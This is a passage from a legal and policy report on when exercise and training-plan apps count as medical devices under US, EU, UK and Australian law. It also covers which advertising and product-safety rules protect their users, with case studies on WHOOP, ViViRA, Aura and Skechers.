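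*Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices*, a separate FDA web page, lists apps that "make exercise or posture suggestions" and, more generally, software that makes decisions or behavioural suggestions about general fitness. A 16-week marathon plan is far more demanding than a reminder to sit up straight, but both are suggestions about fitness. The omission from the 2026 guidance therefore doesn't make ordinary plan-writing apps into devices, though it does mean that FDA has published no analysis of how such a plan could go wrong.

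FDA also warns that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective. A company that advertised this coverage as a safety endorsement would be misleading its customers.

### Health data and warnings in a fitness app

The 2026 guidance gives companies more freedom to display body measurements. A wellness product may use a non-invasive sensor to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart-rate variability, and may relate the results to sleep, activity or recovery. It must not guide medical treatment or be presented as a replacement for an authorised medical device. If it shows values that look like clinical ones, the maker must have validated them, though the maker's own testing can be enough.

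FDA lists features that would take a product out of the wellness category, including diagnostic thresholds, treatment guidance, claims of medical-grade accuracy and references to specific diseases. Read literally, the last item would rule out the statements about living well with a disease that FDA allows elsewhere in the same document. FDA probably meant the list for products that measure the body, since it appears in the section on those products, but the wording isn't limited to them.

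This uncertainty matters for safety features. The designer of an app for the woman on a beta blocker would want it to ask about heart medication and detect an unusual heart rate. The FDA allows an app to notify a user that an evaluation by a health professional may be helpful, as long as it does not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. The app could therefore tell her that her heart rate was outside the usual range for exercise and suggest that she get advice.

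An app might ask whether a user takes beta blockers and, if she does, guide her exercise by perceived effort instead of heart-rate targets. This seems compatible with a wellness purpose because it makes ordinary exercise safer without treating her heart, but FDA gives no example of it. A plan designed to improve her heart condition would be much closer to medical treatment. A cautious company might decide not to ask about health at all, which would make its plans less safe.

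### Devices that FDA chooses not to regulate

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's announced choice not to apply requirements to products that may legally fall under them. Besides its wellness policy, FDA publishes a list of 19 kinds of software that may be devices but that it does not intend to regulate, because they pose a lower risk to the public. Many of these are explicitly intended for patients, unlike wellness products.

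One entry covers games and videos that motivate patients to do their physical therapy exercises at home. Another covers software that gives people with prediabetes (raised blood sugar that is below the level for diagnosing diabetes) guidance or tools to help them become more active. A third covers software that uses details such as age, sex and behavioural risk factors to give preventive recommendations from established authorities. A pre-exercise questionnaire based on professional guidelines might fit the third entry.

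The physical therapy entry concerns motivating patients to do "their" exercises, which suggests that a therapist has already chosen them. If the software chooses the exercises and when to make them harder, it does more of the therapist's job, and the maker can't safely assume that the entry applies. The prediabetes entry fits a generated plan better because it covers guidance on increasing physical activity, which could include a walking schedule.

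FDA's list is not exhaustive, so a company can argue that similar software deserves the same treatment, but FDA may disagree. FDA says it does not intend to enforce the requirements for listed software "at this time", so it may change its position even if the software stays the same.

### One squat programme, five claims

Suppose a company sells an app that schedules squats three times a week and adds repetitions as the user improves. The company then changes how it markets the app without changing the exercises.

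| Claim | Is it legally a device? | What FDA is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Get stronger" | No | Nothing, because the statute excludes it |
| "As part of a healthy lifestyle, exercise may help to reduce the risk of high blood pressure" | Yes, on FDA's reading | Leave it alone under the wellness policy |
| "As part of a healthy lifestyle, exercise may help you live well with knee arthritis" | Yes, on FDA's reading | Probably leave it alone, if the link is well accepted |
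| "A game that keeps you doing the squats your physical therapist chose" | Possibly | Leave it alone under the software list |
| "Treats knee arthritis" | Yes | Apply the device rules |

The blood-pressure claim closely follows one of FDA's examples. The agency has no matching example for arthritis, so the company would need publications or professional statements showing that exercise helps people live with the disease. It would also have to keep to the cautious wording, because "reduces arthritis pain" is a treatment claim. FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) gives a wearable that reduces arthritis pain as an example of a product outside the healthy-lifestyle exclusion.

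A claim about recovery from surgery would also be risky for the company. FDA does not accept a claim as a wellness claim if it promises to treat muscle atrophy or to restore a function impaired by a disease or condition. "Rebuild your knee after ligament surgery" is much closer to these claims than to "get stronger". But an ordinary 10 km plan normally stays outside device law because its purpose is general fitness, even if a runner recovering from that surgery buys it.

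The risk of injury hardly changes from one row to the next, so a system based on claims does not sort training plans by how likely they are to injure people. A person with a damaged knee could be hurt as easily by the "get stronger" programme as by the one that "treats knee arthritis", and perhaps more easily if the arthritis version includes gentler options. There is still a reason to treat the two differently, because someone who buys a treatment may rely on it instead of seeing a doctor.

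A developer can't always avoid regulation by changing an app's slogan. If an app marketed with the phrase "get stronger" asked users to rate the severity of their arthritis and then chose squat depths to relieve the pain, FDA could use that design as evidence of a medical purpose.

### What device status would add

A maker's obligations depend on the device's class. Class I devices are subject to general controls, which apply to all devices. Class II devices are also subject to special controls, such as performance standards, patient registries or monitoring after sale. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, and the maker must provide evidence that the device is safe and effective to get it.

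For a training app, device status could bring these duties:

- The company would register with FDA and list the product.
- It would follow FDA's labelling rules.
- It would run a quality management system, with documented procedures for designing the software, handling complaints and correcting faults.
- It would submit the product for review before sale, if its type requires this.
- It would report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to FDA.

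Some class II devices are exempt from FDA review before sale. For many others, the maker files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA might therefore regulate an arthritis app without requiring a large clinical trial. Device status can also affect an injury lawsuit, though it doesn't decide whether the user wins.

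Injury reporting would help fill the gap in the evidence about harm. In its 2022 and 2024 reports to Congress, FDA found no new direct effects of healthy-lifestyle software on patient safety. The agency acknowledged that its figures for all excluded software might be too low, because nobody has to report injuries from products that are not devices.

Even a complete search would have missed many of the injuries that runners complain about, because the report counted a negative effect on safety only if it led to a serious adverse event, such as death, hospitalisation, permanent damage or treatment needed to prevent such damage. A shin stress fracture that heals with two months of rest might not qualify. The search for published studies and injury reports also ended in July 2024, well before the complaints about Runna became widely known. The finding is weak evidence that these apps are safe,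 and it gives no injury rate for any of them.

A reporting duty could let a cluster of similar fractures prompt an investigation before physical therapists told newspapers about them. However, a company may not learn that a user was hurt, and a count of reports is not an injury rate.

### The dispute over WHOOP

WHOOP sells a wristband that tracks exercise, sleep and recovery. In 2025 its Blood Pressure Insights feature began giving users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The company argued that the feature was healthy-lifestyle software under section 520(o)(1)(B) because it did not diagnose or treat any disease.

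FDA disagreed. After two meetings with WHOOP in May, it wrote in its *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July that the company was selling an unauthorised medical device. The agency reasoned that a blood-pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, even if the maker never mentions diagnosis. It noted that it had already cleared other blood-pressure monitors as devices when their labels did not mention those conditions.

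The product's design and marketing supported FDA's argument. WHOOP showed the estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range, and its website promised "medical-grade health & performance insights". FDA said the company's disclaimers did not outweigh this, and it had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. For other wellness apps, a "not a medical device" notice likewise offers little protection when the product's main output has an obvious medical use.

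FDA also rejected the argument that the feature was low risk, because a falsely low estimate could reassure someone with high blood pressure. If a doctor then measured a higher value, the doctor and patient might both attribute it to nerves at the clinic, and the delay in treatment could contribute to a stroke, heart attack or kidney failure. The agency gave WHOOP 15 business days to respond and warned that it could seize products, seek an injunction or impose financial penalties.

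WHOOP refused to disable the feature, Bloomberg Law reported in August 2025 (*Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*). In *Blood Pressure Rising* (2025), Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, lawyers who advise device companies, called FDA's approach aggressive. They noted that less than a month before the letter, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told Congress that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, and had named WHOOP as an example.

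In its January 2026 guidance, FDA changed its position on risk. One new example is a wristband that assesses activity and recovery and estimates blood pressure with an optical sensor. FDA now considers such a product low risk if the maker has validated the blood-pressure values and does not suggest a medical use.

FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) told WHOOP that FDA did not intend to enforce the device requirements, because of changes to the feature and its labelling and in line with the new guidance. The letter did not describe the changes. Reuter (2026), in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*, reported that the changes had satisfied FDA's requirements for wellness devices.

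FDA allowed WHOOP to continue with a modified version of its feature, but limited the decision to that version and did not withdraw its view that the original feature was a device. The guidance also leaves open whether some low-risk wellness products are devices. In it, FDA states that the apps that play relaxing music or log workouts are not devices, but it makes no such statement about the wristband that estimates blood pressure, which it calls only a low-risk wellness product. A future FDA could therefore return to its 2025 position without new legislation, although it would have to explain the change.

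The case is a limited guide to training plans because blood pressure is a standard medical measurement, while a schedule of squats or runs is obviously useful for ordinary fitness. FDA also accepts heart-rate monitoring during recreation as a wellness purpose. And the dispute was about whether an estimate might mislead users about their health, not whether the product gave dangerous instructions.

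### Is light regulation justified?

FDA's warning to WHOOP contains a serious argument against the agency's later policy. An inaccurate blood-pressure estimate can delay treatment whether or not the company calls it a wellness feature. The 2026 guidance addresses accuracy by requiring validated values, but it accepts the manufacturer's own testing. FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products for compliance, so customers have to trust that the company tested the feature properly on people like them.

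The policy is even weaker for generated plans, because it does not require them to be validated. A company that displays clinical-looking blood-pressure values should have evidence that they are right, but device law does not require a company that tells a beginner how far to run to have evidence that its plans suit beginners. Other laws may require the company to support its advertising, and consumer product safety law may apply to some wellness products, but neither requires a review of the plan before sale.

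In comments for the 2024 report, a member of the public argued that even low-risk products carry some risk, so a product with no measurable benefit exposes its users only to risk. FDA does not require a wellness app to show any benefit.

Supporters of light regulation also have good arguments. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the 2026 guidance is meant to give companies clear boundaries, so that products that only provide information can operate without FDA oversight. The firm also connects the guidance with the administration's interest in using wearables to prevent and manage chronic disease. A small developer can offer a walking plan at little cost if it doesn't have to set up a medical quality system first.

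Many people need encouragement to exercise, and some digital tools provide it. One study in FDA's report found that joining a leaderboard raised wearable users' physical activity by 3.5%, and that previously sedentary users took 15% more steps. Most of the wearable studies found that activity rose at first but use declined over time. FDA included studies regardless of their quality, and these tested activity tracking and competition rather than generated plans. The findings support making simple tools easy to sell, but they provide little evidence about whether an unsupervised marathon plan does more good than harm.

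Another argument for light regulation is that magazines and personal trainers give people training plans without FDA approval, and no study has shown that apps injure more people than these do. Review before sale could also slow improvements. Runna changed its beginner plans soon after the complaints began, and it might have taken longer if it had needed to submit every important change to a regulator.

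The comparison with a magazine is only partly apt, because a magazine's publisher prints one plan without knowing who is reading it. An app can collect information about injuries, record every run and change the next session for millions of people at once. Its maker can repeat the same mistake more widely than a publisher can, but also has much better information for detecting it.

The present evidence makes a stronger case for a duty to report serious injuries than for FDA approval of every training app, which it does not justify. Reporting would cost far less than premarket review and would show whether more regulation is necessary. FDA cannot impose this duty under its device rules because the exclusion exempts fitness software from all of them, so Congress would have to create it.

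### Chatbots and generative AI

The function-by-function test is hard to apply to general chatbots because the same chatbot can write a 5 km training schedule for a healthy student and a rehabilitation programme for someone who has just had a heart attack. The schedule clearly has a fitness purpose, but if a company advertised the chatbot for cardiac rehabilitation, that use would clearly be medical.

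The difficult case is a company that offers a general assistant and knows that people ask it for medical exercise advice. FDA does not treat general-purpose products as devices when their makers do not intend a medical use, and the company could rely on this. But FDA could cite design choices as evidence of a medical purpose, such as a feature that retrieves medical records and adapts exercises to a diagnosis. In the WHOOP case, FDA also used customers' behaviour as evidence that WHOOP's disclaimers had failed. It has not established that customers' medical use alone can make a general chatbot a device.

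The exclusion for software that supports clinical decisions would not cover a chatbot that writes a rehabilitation plan directly for a patient. Under section 520(o)(1)(E), the software must give its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the reasons for them independently.

In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Any policy that follows could clarify when a chatbot's exercise advice becomes medical and what its maker should test. But it could not override the statutory exclusion, so an LLM that writes plans purely for fitness would stay outside FDA's ordinary device rules unless Congress changed the law.

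## When is the same app a medical device in Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia?

Medical-device law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia normally covers a programme sold to treat back pain but not a half-marathon plan sold for fitness. The American test also depends mainly on intended use and gives much the same result. The systems differ more in how strictly they regulate apps that count as devices, and in whether anyone independent checks those apps before sale.

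### The EU definition

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) covers software that its manufacturer intends for one of several medical purposes. These include preventing or monitoring disease, treating or alleviating disease, injury or disability, and modifying the anatomy or a physiological process.

Read literally, the last purpose could cover any strength programme, since bigger muscles are a change in anatomy. But Recital 19 of the Regulation states that software "intended for life-style and well-being purposes" is not a medical device, and neither is general-purpose software used in a healthcare setting. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not binding, so the European exclusion has a slightly weaker legal basis than the American one, which Congress wrote into the statute.

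The Regulation's list of medical purposes includes preventing disease but not preventing injury. A running app that promises fewer injuries doesn't obviously have a medical purpose, but one that promises to prevent high blood pressure does. The Regulation also has no equivalent of FDA's policy of not regulating apps over cautiously worded claims about disease risk, so a slogan that is safe for an American company could make its app a medical device in Europe.

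The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of national representatives chaired by the European Commission, issued more detailed advice in 2019, titled *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745*. The Commission announced a revised version in *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

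Both versions state that the risk of harm does not determine whether software is a device. A late draft of MDCG's 2025 revision lists fitness apps among the products the rules do not cover. It also gives an example of an exercise app that they do cover, one that uses data about a patient's musculoskeletal condition to recommend personalised rehabilitation exercises and relieve the pain.

### What the maker claims and what the app does

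The leading case on software is Snitem, named after the French trade association that brought it. In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, the Court of Justice considered software that helped doctors prescribe medicines. One function checked the drugs a doctor was considering against the patient's data for contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The Court held that this function was a medical device, even though the software did not act on the human body.

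The Court also requires that the maker intend a specifically medical purpose, so use in a medical context alone does not make a product a medical device. Like the FDA, the Court judges each part of a product separately, so only the medical modules need a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements.

Under Snitem, the safety question that would have helped the woman on a beta blocker could make an app a medical device. An app that asks about heart medication and then changes the plan uses personal data to look for a contraindication, as the software in Snitem did. Its maker could answer that the Snitem software supported the treatment of disease, while the app only makes ordinary exercise safer. That seems the better view, but the judgment doesn't settle it, and a cautious company might leave the safety question out, as it might in the United States.

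The Court returned to the definition on 2 July 2026 in Diagramm Halbach, a case about blank hospital wristbands that the manufacturer had advertised with statistics on medical errors. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the Court held that a product is a medical device only if its maker's statements indicate a medical use and it can objectively perform a medical function. The wristbands met neither requirement because they only identified patients. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* concludes that background information in an advertisement isn't decisive if it doesn't describe what the product is for.

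A fitness company can therefore probably mention that inactivity is bad for the heart without turning its app into a device. The second requirement is less useful for distinguishing between exercise apps. A wristband cannot treat anything, but the same squats can serve fitness or treatment, so classification still depends mainly on the maker's claims. However, Osborne Clarke warns that removing medical language will not take a true device outside the Regulation.

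The same reasoning protects most general chatbots, because their developers do not offer them for a medical purpose.

### Rule 11 and the risk classes

The EU sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. The maker of ordinary class I software can itself declare that the product complies. Before selling a device in class IIa or above, the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices.

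Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the Regulation sets the class of most medical software:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa.
- It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.
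- All other software is in class I.

MDCG reads the first of these provisions so broadly that it applies to medical software in general. As a result, virtually no medical software is in class I, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. MDCG chooses among the higher classes by combining the seriousness of the patient's condition with the importance of the software's output. Software that treats a condition is in class IIa if the condition is non-serious, IIb if it is serious, and III if it is critical.

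Under this scheme, a programme for ordinary back pain would be in class IIa. One that sets exercise for people recovering from a heart attack would probably be in class IIb, and a regulator could argue for class III because a badly chosen session might kill someone. The risk of harm therefore strongly affects an app's class in Europe, but only if the maker's claims make the app a medical device in the first place.

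### ViViRA, an exercise app on prescription

A 2019 German law allows doctors to prescribe certain health apps, and the statutory health insurers pay for them. One of these apps is ViViRA, a home exercise programme for back pain. It gives the user four exercises a day, with video, audio and written instructions. After each exercise the user reports any pain and whether they managed every repetition, and an algorithm designed with orthopaedic surgeons and physiotherapists adjusts the difficulty. No therapist has to supervise the training, so ViViRA generates plans automatically, as a running app does.

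To be listed permanently on the official list of prescribable apps, a company must prove in a comparative study, usually a randomised trial, that its app benefits patients, according to a course handout by CME-Verlag (2025). A company that has not finished such a study can get a provisional listing if its existing data make a benefit likely. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps to list. It listed ViViRA permanently for back pain on 17 February 2022, according to Vivira's *BfArM bestätigt medizinischen Nutzen* (2022).

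*The Effect of an App-Based Home Exercise Program on Self-reported Pain Intensity* (Weise, 2022) reports the trial, which compared 108 people who used the app for 12 weeks with 105 who were assigned to physiotherapy. On a scale of 0 to 10, average pain fell from 6.4 to 3.1 in the app group, a drop of 3.35 points, and by 0.91 points in the physiotherapy group. The difference between the groups was 2.44 points (95% confidence interval 1.95 to 2.92).

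This is far better evidence than any wellness app in this field has published, but it does not show that the app's exercises are better than a physiotherapist's. The participants knew which treatment they had and rated their own pain. The app group also had more opportunity to exercise. Three sessions a week of about 15 minutes each add up to about nine hours over 12 weeks, compared with one and a half to five hours for 6 to 12 physiotherapy sessions of 15 to 25 minutes. Vivira Health Lab, which makes the app, also took part in the study.

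The trial is even weaker evidence of safety for the public. Investigators examined applicants in person and excluded those who had had a heart attack, a slipped disc, osteoporosis, joint surgery or many other problems. The researchers asked about adverse events three times, but they chose the trial's size to detect a change in pain. If the app seriously injured one user in 200, a group of 108 users would still have a 58% chance of having no serious injuries.

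Vivira's *Instruction for use* (2023) applies many of these exclusions to ordinary users. A doctor should confirm that the app is suitable, and people with a history of heart disease, low bone density or a slipped disc should not use it unless a doctor clears them. The instructions also warn that a wrong answer in the app may lead to unsuitable exercises. But people could use the app without a prescription, and a doctor's check then depended on them reading and following the instructions.

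About 41% of the trial's app group had a diagnosis of lower back pain with sciatica, which usually causes pain down the leg. Yet the 2023 instructions tell users to select "non-specific back pain" only if they feel nothing radiating into their legs. The warning may just be cautious, but many of the trial's participants resembled people who should not select that programme under the instructions.

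Vivira describes the app as a class I device under the current Regulation. However, the app closely resembles MDCG's example of personalised exercises for musculoskeletal pain, and MDCG's reading of Rule 11 would put such an app in class IIa. The company's information sheet does not explain why it chose class I. Vivira might argue that the app delivers exercise directly instead of informing a treatment decision, but choosing the next exercise from a patient's pain report is arguably such a decision.

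If the app was correctly placed in class I, device law did not require a notified body to assess it before sale. The demand for a randomised trial came from the rules on what German insurers pay for. Device law does require makers to support medical claims with clinical evidence, monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, but it does not require a randomised trial for every app.

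A wellness app could show the same four exercises under the slogan "build a stronger back" without meeting any of these requirements. People with slipped discs might choose it because their backs hurt, and might see weaker warnings than ViViRA's users do.

### The proposal to change the EU rules

On 16 December 2025 the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the device rules and rewrite Rule 11. A Commission official said the aim was to match the class of software more closely to clinical risk and avoid high classes where the effect on patients is limited, according to a meeting report by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The official admitted it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

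Lawyers disagree about how much the reform would change. Baker McKenzie (2025) expects lower classes for some software and notes that the current rule affects most apps that patients use to manage their own conditions. But *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, in Solicitors Journal, says almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above. The classification determines whether an independent body has to review a back-pain app. Fitness apps would remain outside the rules either way, so the reform would not help their users.

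The proposal is not yet law, so the existing Rule 11 still applies. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The member states have their own position, which the German testing association TÜV-Verband criticised for leaving safety gaps by reducing independent checks. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states must then agree on one text.

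### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law also requires a notified body to assess the product. Under this rule, a back-pain app that uses AI would be high-risk in class IIa but not in class I. Vivira's choice of class would therefore also affect whether it is high-risk, if its algorithm counted as AI. It might not, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The makers of many template-based running apps could argue the same.

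Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of their data, keep records and allow human oversight. The Act also lists high-risk uses outside product law, such as pricing health insurance, but ordinary fitness coaching is not among them. The Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, including how far a maker can exclude a use from a system's intended purpose, according to MHC's *Digital Health Mid-year Review 2026* (2026).

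The provider of an ordinary wellness chatbot has much lighter duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also requires providers to mark generated text so that machines can detect it, and since February 2025 it has banned seriously harmful manipulation. None of these rules requires anyone to test whether a marathon plan is safe for a beginner.

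The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The AI omnibus, an amending law on which Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026, would delay this to 2 August 2028. Gleiss Lutz noted after the deal that formal adoption was still pending. The separate device proposal would go further by moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission could then introduce such requirements through device law.

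### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implement the older EU directive that the Court interpreted in Snitem, so that judgment remains a useful guide to British law. Diagramm Halbach was decided after Brexit and does not bind British courts. Northern Ireland follows the current EU Regulation.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether an app is a medical device based on the purpose its maker states in the labelling, instructions and promotional material. Under its guidance on apps, monitoring general fitness, health or wellbeing is not usually a medical purpose. The rules therefore cover an app that claims to treat back pain but not a half-marathon planner.

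Great Britain has no equivalent of Rule 11, so much stand-alone medical software is in class I. The maker declares that the app complies and registers it with the MHRA, without an independent assessment. A cardiac programme could be in a higher class if it also monitored the user's heart for signs of danger. Since 2022, the government has planned to bring software classes closer to international risk categories, which would move many products into a higher class. Since June 2025, makers of medical devices, including class I devices, have had stricter duties to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, but makers of fitness apps have no such duties.

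In September 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare, which was to recommend a new framework during 2026. Its recommendations are advisory, and changing the 2002 Regulations requires legislation. Because the Commission covers healthcare, a plan generator sold purely for fitness is a borderline case for it.

### Australia

Australia defines a medical device similarly but, since February 2021, has expressly excluded several kinds of software. One exclusion covers coaching software that aims to improve general health through weight, diet, exercise and the like. This fits a generated training plan better than Europe's brief recital does, but it does not cover software intended for clinical practice or for managing a serious disease or condition.

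Another exclusion covers software that consumers use to manage a non-serious condition, unless the software recommends a specific treatment. An app that logs back pain might be excluded, but one that chooses exercises to relieve the pain probably would not be.

Australia also has a classification rule for software that provides therapy by giving people information, which suits exercise programmes well. The class rises with the harm the therapy could do, from class I where no harm is likely to class III where it could cause death or a severe deterioration. This rule avoids the argument Vivira might have in Europe about whether an exercise is a treatment or only information for a treatment decision.

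In July 2025, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's device regulator, published the results of a review of its software and AI rules and identified some exclusions for further consultation. Narrowing the exclusion for coaching software could bring some fitness plans under device law without changing Australia's basic definition of a medical device.

### Three programmes compared

The first programme in the table is the half-marathon plan for the woman on a beta blocker. Her medication does not change its classification. The other two are programmes that their makers claim treat back pain and rehabilitate heart patients, respectively. The table gives the most likely classes for these two, but the actual classes would depend on the exact claims and functions.

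| Programme | European Union | Great Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon plan | Not a device | Not a device | Excluded as general exercise coaching |
| Back-pain programme | Device, class IIa on MDCG's reading, though Vivira puts its app in class I | Device, probably class I | Device, probably class IIa if unsuitable exercises could cause harm |
| Cardiac rehabilitation programme | Device, probably class IIb and possibly III | Device, class I or higher if it monitors the heart | Device, class IIb or III depending on the harm it could cause |

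## Which rules protect users when the app is not a medical device?

Companies whose fitness apps are not medical devices must still follow rules on advertising, product safety and professional licensing, as well as Apple's or Google's own rules if they sell through those stores. These rules don't normally require anyone to check a training plan before a user follows it. They would do little to protect the woman on a beta blocker, whose app set an unreachable heart-rate target and lengthened her long run too quickly.

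### Unsupported health claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company must have evidence for a factual claim before making it. For health claims, the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which roughly means research done objectively by qualified people using accepted methods. It generally expects randomised controlled trials in humans, according to its 2022 guidance on health products, which also covers apps.

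The FTC applied this standard to Aura Labs, which sold an app called Instant Blood Pressure for $3.99 to $4.99. Users put a finger over the phone's rear camera and held the phone to their chest. According to the FTC, Aura claimed the app was as accurate as an arm cuff, but its readings were significantly less accurate. Sales passed $600,000 in a year, or at least 120,000 purchases at those prices.

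Aura settled in December 2016. The court order bars it from making health claims without scientific evidence. It also subjects Aura to compliance checks for ten years, according to Inside Privacy's *Blood pressure app settles FTC deception charges*. The order imposed a $595,945.27 judgment but suspended payment because Aura and its founder could not afford it.

The case against the shoe company Skechers involved far more money. Skechers had advertised that its Shape-ups would tone muscles and help people lose weight better than ordinary fitness shoes. One endorsement came from a chiropractor who was married to a Skechers marketing executive and had been paid by the company to study the shoes. The FTC alleged that the study did not produce the advertised results. In 2012 Skechers agreed to pay $40 million, without admitting that it had broken the law, and buyers could claim refunds.

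The settlement also bars Skechers from making fitness claims for its toning shoes without scientific evidence. For claims about strengthening, the company needs at least one adequate and well-controlled human study, according to Ad Law Access' *Skechers agrees to pay $40 million to settle charges* (2012).

These orders bind only the two companies, but they suggest what the FTC might expect from a training app. Ordinary research on strength training supports a claim like "Get stronger", but "Get stronger 40% faster than with a human coach" would need a proper comparison. Runna's estimate of 43% fewer injuries would also need one if the company used it in an advertisement.

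The Supreme Court made it harder for the FTC to recover money when it ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency could not use its usual court procedure to obtain refunds. The FTC can still ask a court to stop a deceptive claim, but to get money back it usually has to follow a longer procedure or show that a company broke a specific rule.

If the woman's app had promised "safe heart-rate zones for your body", the FTC could demand evidence that the zones were safe for people on heart medication. She cannot sue under the FTC Act herself, and at best she might get her subscription fee back through an FTC case.

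### Truthful advertising for a dangerous plan

Suppose the company had advertised only "a half-marathon plan based on your age and recent running". That description would be true, even though the plan is unsafe for her. The FTC could argue that the words "your target heart rate" imply that the number suits the user, and that the company misled her by not mentioning beta blockers. A prominent warning would largely answer that argument, but the target would be no safer for a user who overlooked the warning. It would be even harder to call the longer run deceptive, because the calendar shows that it is 11 km.

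The ban on unfair practices could reach such an app. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC has applied this test to a physical danger before. In 1984 it decided that International Harvester had acted unfairly, though not deceptively, by not adequately warning farmers that hot fuel could spray out of its tractors when they opened the fuel cap. Accidents were rare, but the burns were severe and a warning would have cost little.

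The app's failure to ask about medication fits this reasoning fairly well. Most users don't know that a beta blocker makes the usual formula unreliable, and adding the question would cost the company almost nothing. The company would reply that users can slow down when a run feels too hard. It would also point out that an unreachable target is not an injury, and that the FTC would have to show that such targets are likely to hurt people.

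The jump in distance is more clearly linked to injury but harder to call unfair. The earlier rough figures imply about 1.6 extra injuries per 1,000 runs with a jump of this size. If the jump itself causes them, an app that schedules one such run a month for each of 2 million users would cause about 3,200 extra injuries a month. That total is substantial, even though the risk to each runner is small. But a gentler plan takes longer to prepare someone for a race, so the FTC would have to decide how much extra risk faster preparation justifies.

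The FTC could therefore bring an unfairness case, but this would be a new use of the law, and the agency has to choose its cases. After the Aura settlement, similar blood-pressure apps were still on sale, some labelled as pranks or entertainment. When asked why, the agency cited its limited resources, according to Consumerist's *Pressing Your Phone Camera Against Your Finger* (2016).

### American product safety law

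The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can seek recalls of dangerous consumer products. A company must tell the CPSC, normally within 24 hours, if it learns that a product may have a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or may pose an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

This duty may not cover an app sold on its own. The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a consumer product as an "article", or a component of one, for consumers to use at home, in recreation or elsewhere. Congress passed the Act in 1972 and did not mention software. A smartwatch is clearly an article, and the program that runs it is arguably a component. A running app downloaded to a phone the user already owns fits the definition less well.

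The battery in Fitbit's Ionic watch could overheat and burn the wearer. In January 2025, Fitbit agreed to pay a $12.25 million penalty over the CPSC's allegation that it had not immediately reported the danger. If the watch's coaching software had instead caused stress fractures in thousands of people, the CPSC would first have had to show that bad training advice could be a defect in the watch.

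Device law leaves another gap because medical devices are generally outside the CPSC's authority over consumer products, as FDA explains in a footnote to its wellness guidance. An app that says exercise "may help to reduce the risk of high blood pressure" could fall outside the CPSC's main powers because it is a device, while FDA's wellness policy spares it from injury reporting. The CPSC may still have power over some devices under other statutes.

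An app sold only for fitness is not a medical device, so it doesn't fall into this gap. But the woman would still have to persuade the Consumer Product Safety Commission that her app was an "article".

### Product safety in the EU

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024. It defines a product as "any item, whether or not it is interconnected to other items", that consumers are likely to use, including items supplied free or as part of a service. This definition is broader than the American one, but it doesn't mention software either.

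The Regulation does tell companies to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when they assess its safety. This clearly matters for a watch that adapts its owner's training. It also supports the argument that an app alone can be a product, since software performs those functions. But the EU's new Product Liability Directive names software expressly, which suggests that lawmakers would have named it in the Regulation too if they had meant to cover it. Until a court decides, a cautious company should assume that the Regulation may cover its app.

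If it does, European users have much better protection than Americans. In normal or reasonably foreseeable use, a product must present no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection. A company can easily foresee that some 52-year-olds take beta blockers. It would have to assess the risk to them before selling the app, although no outside body would check the assessment.

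The manufacturer must also investigate complaints and keep a register of them. If it learns that its product has caused a death or a serious injury, even a temporary one, it must notify the authorities without undue delay. A stress fracture that stops someone running for two months could qualify, but the company might deny that the plan caused it.

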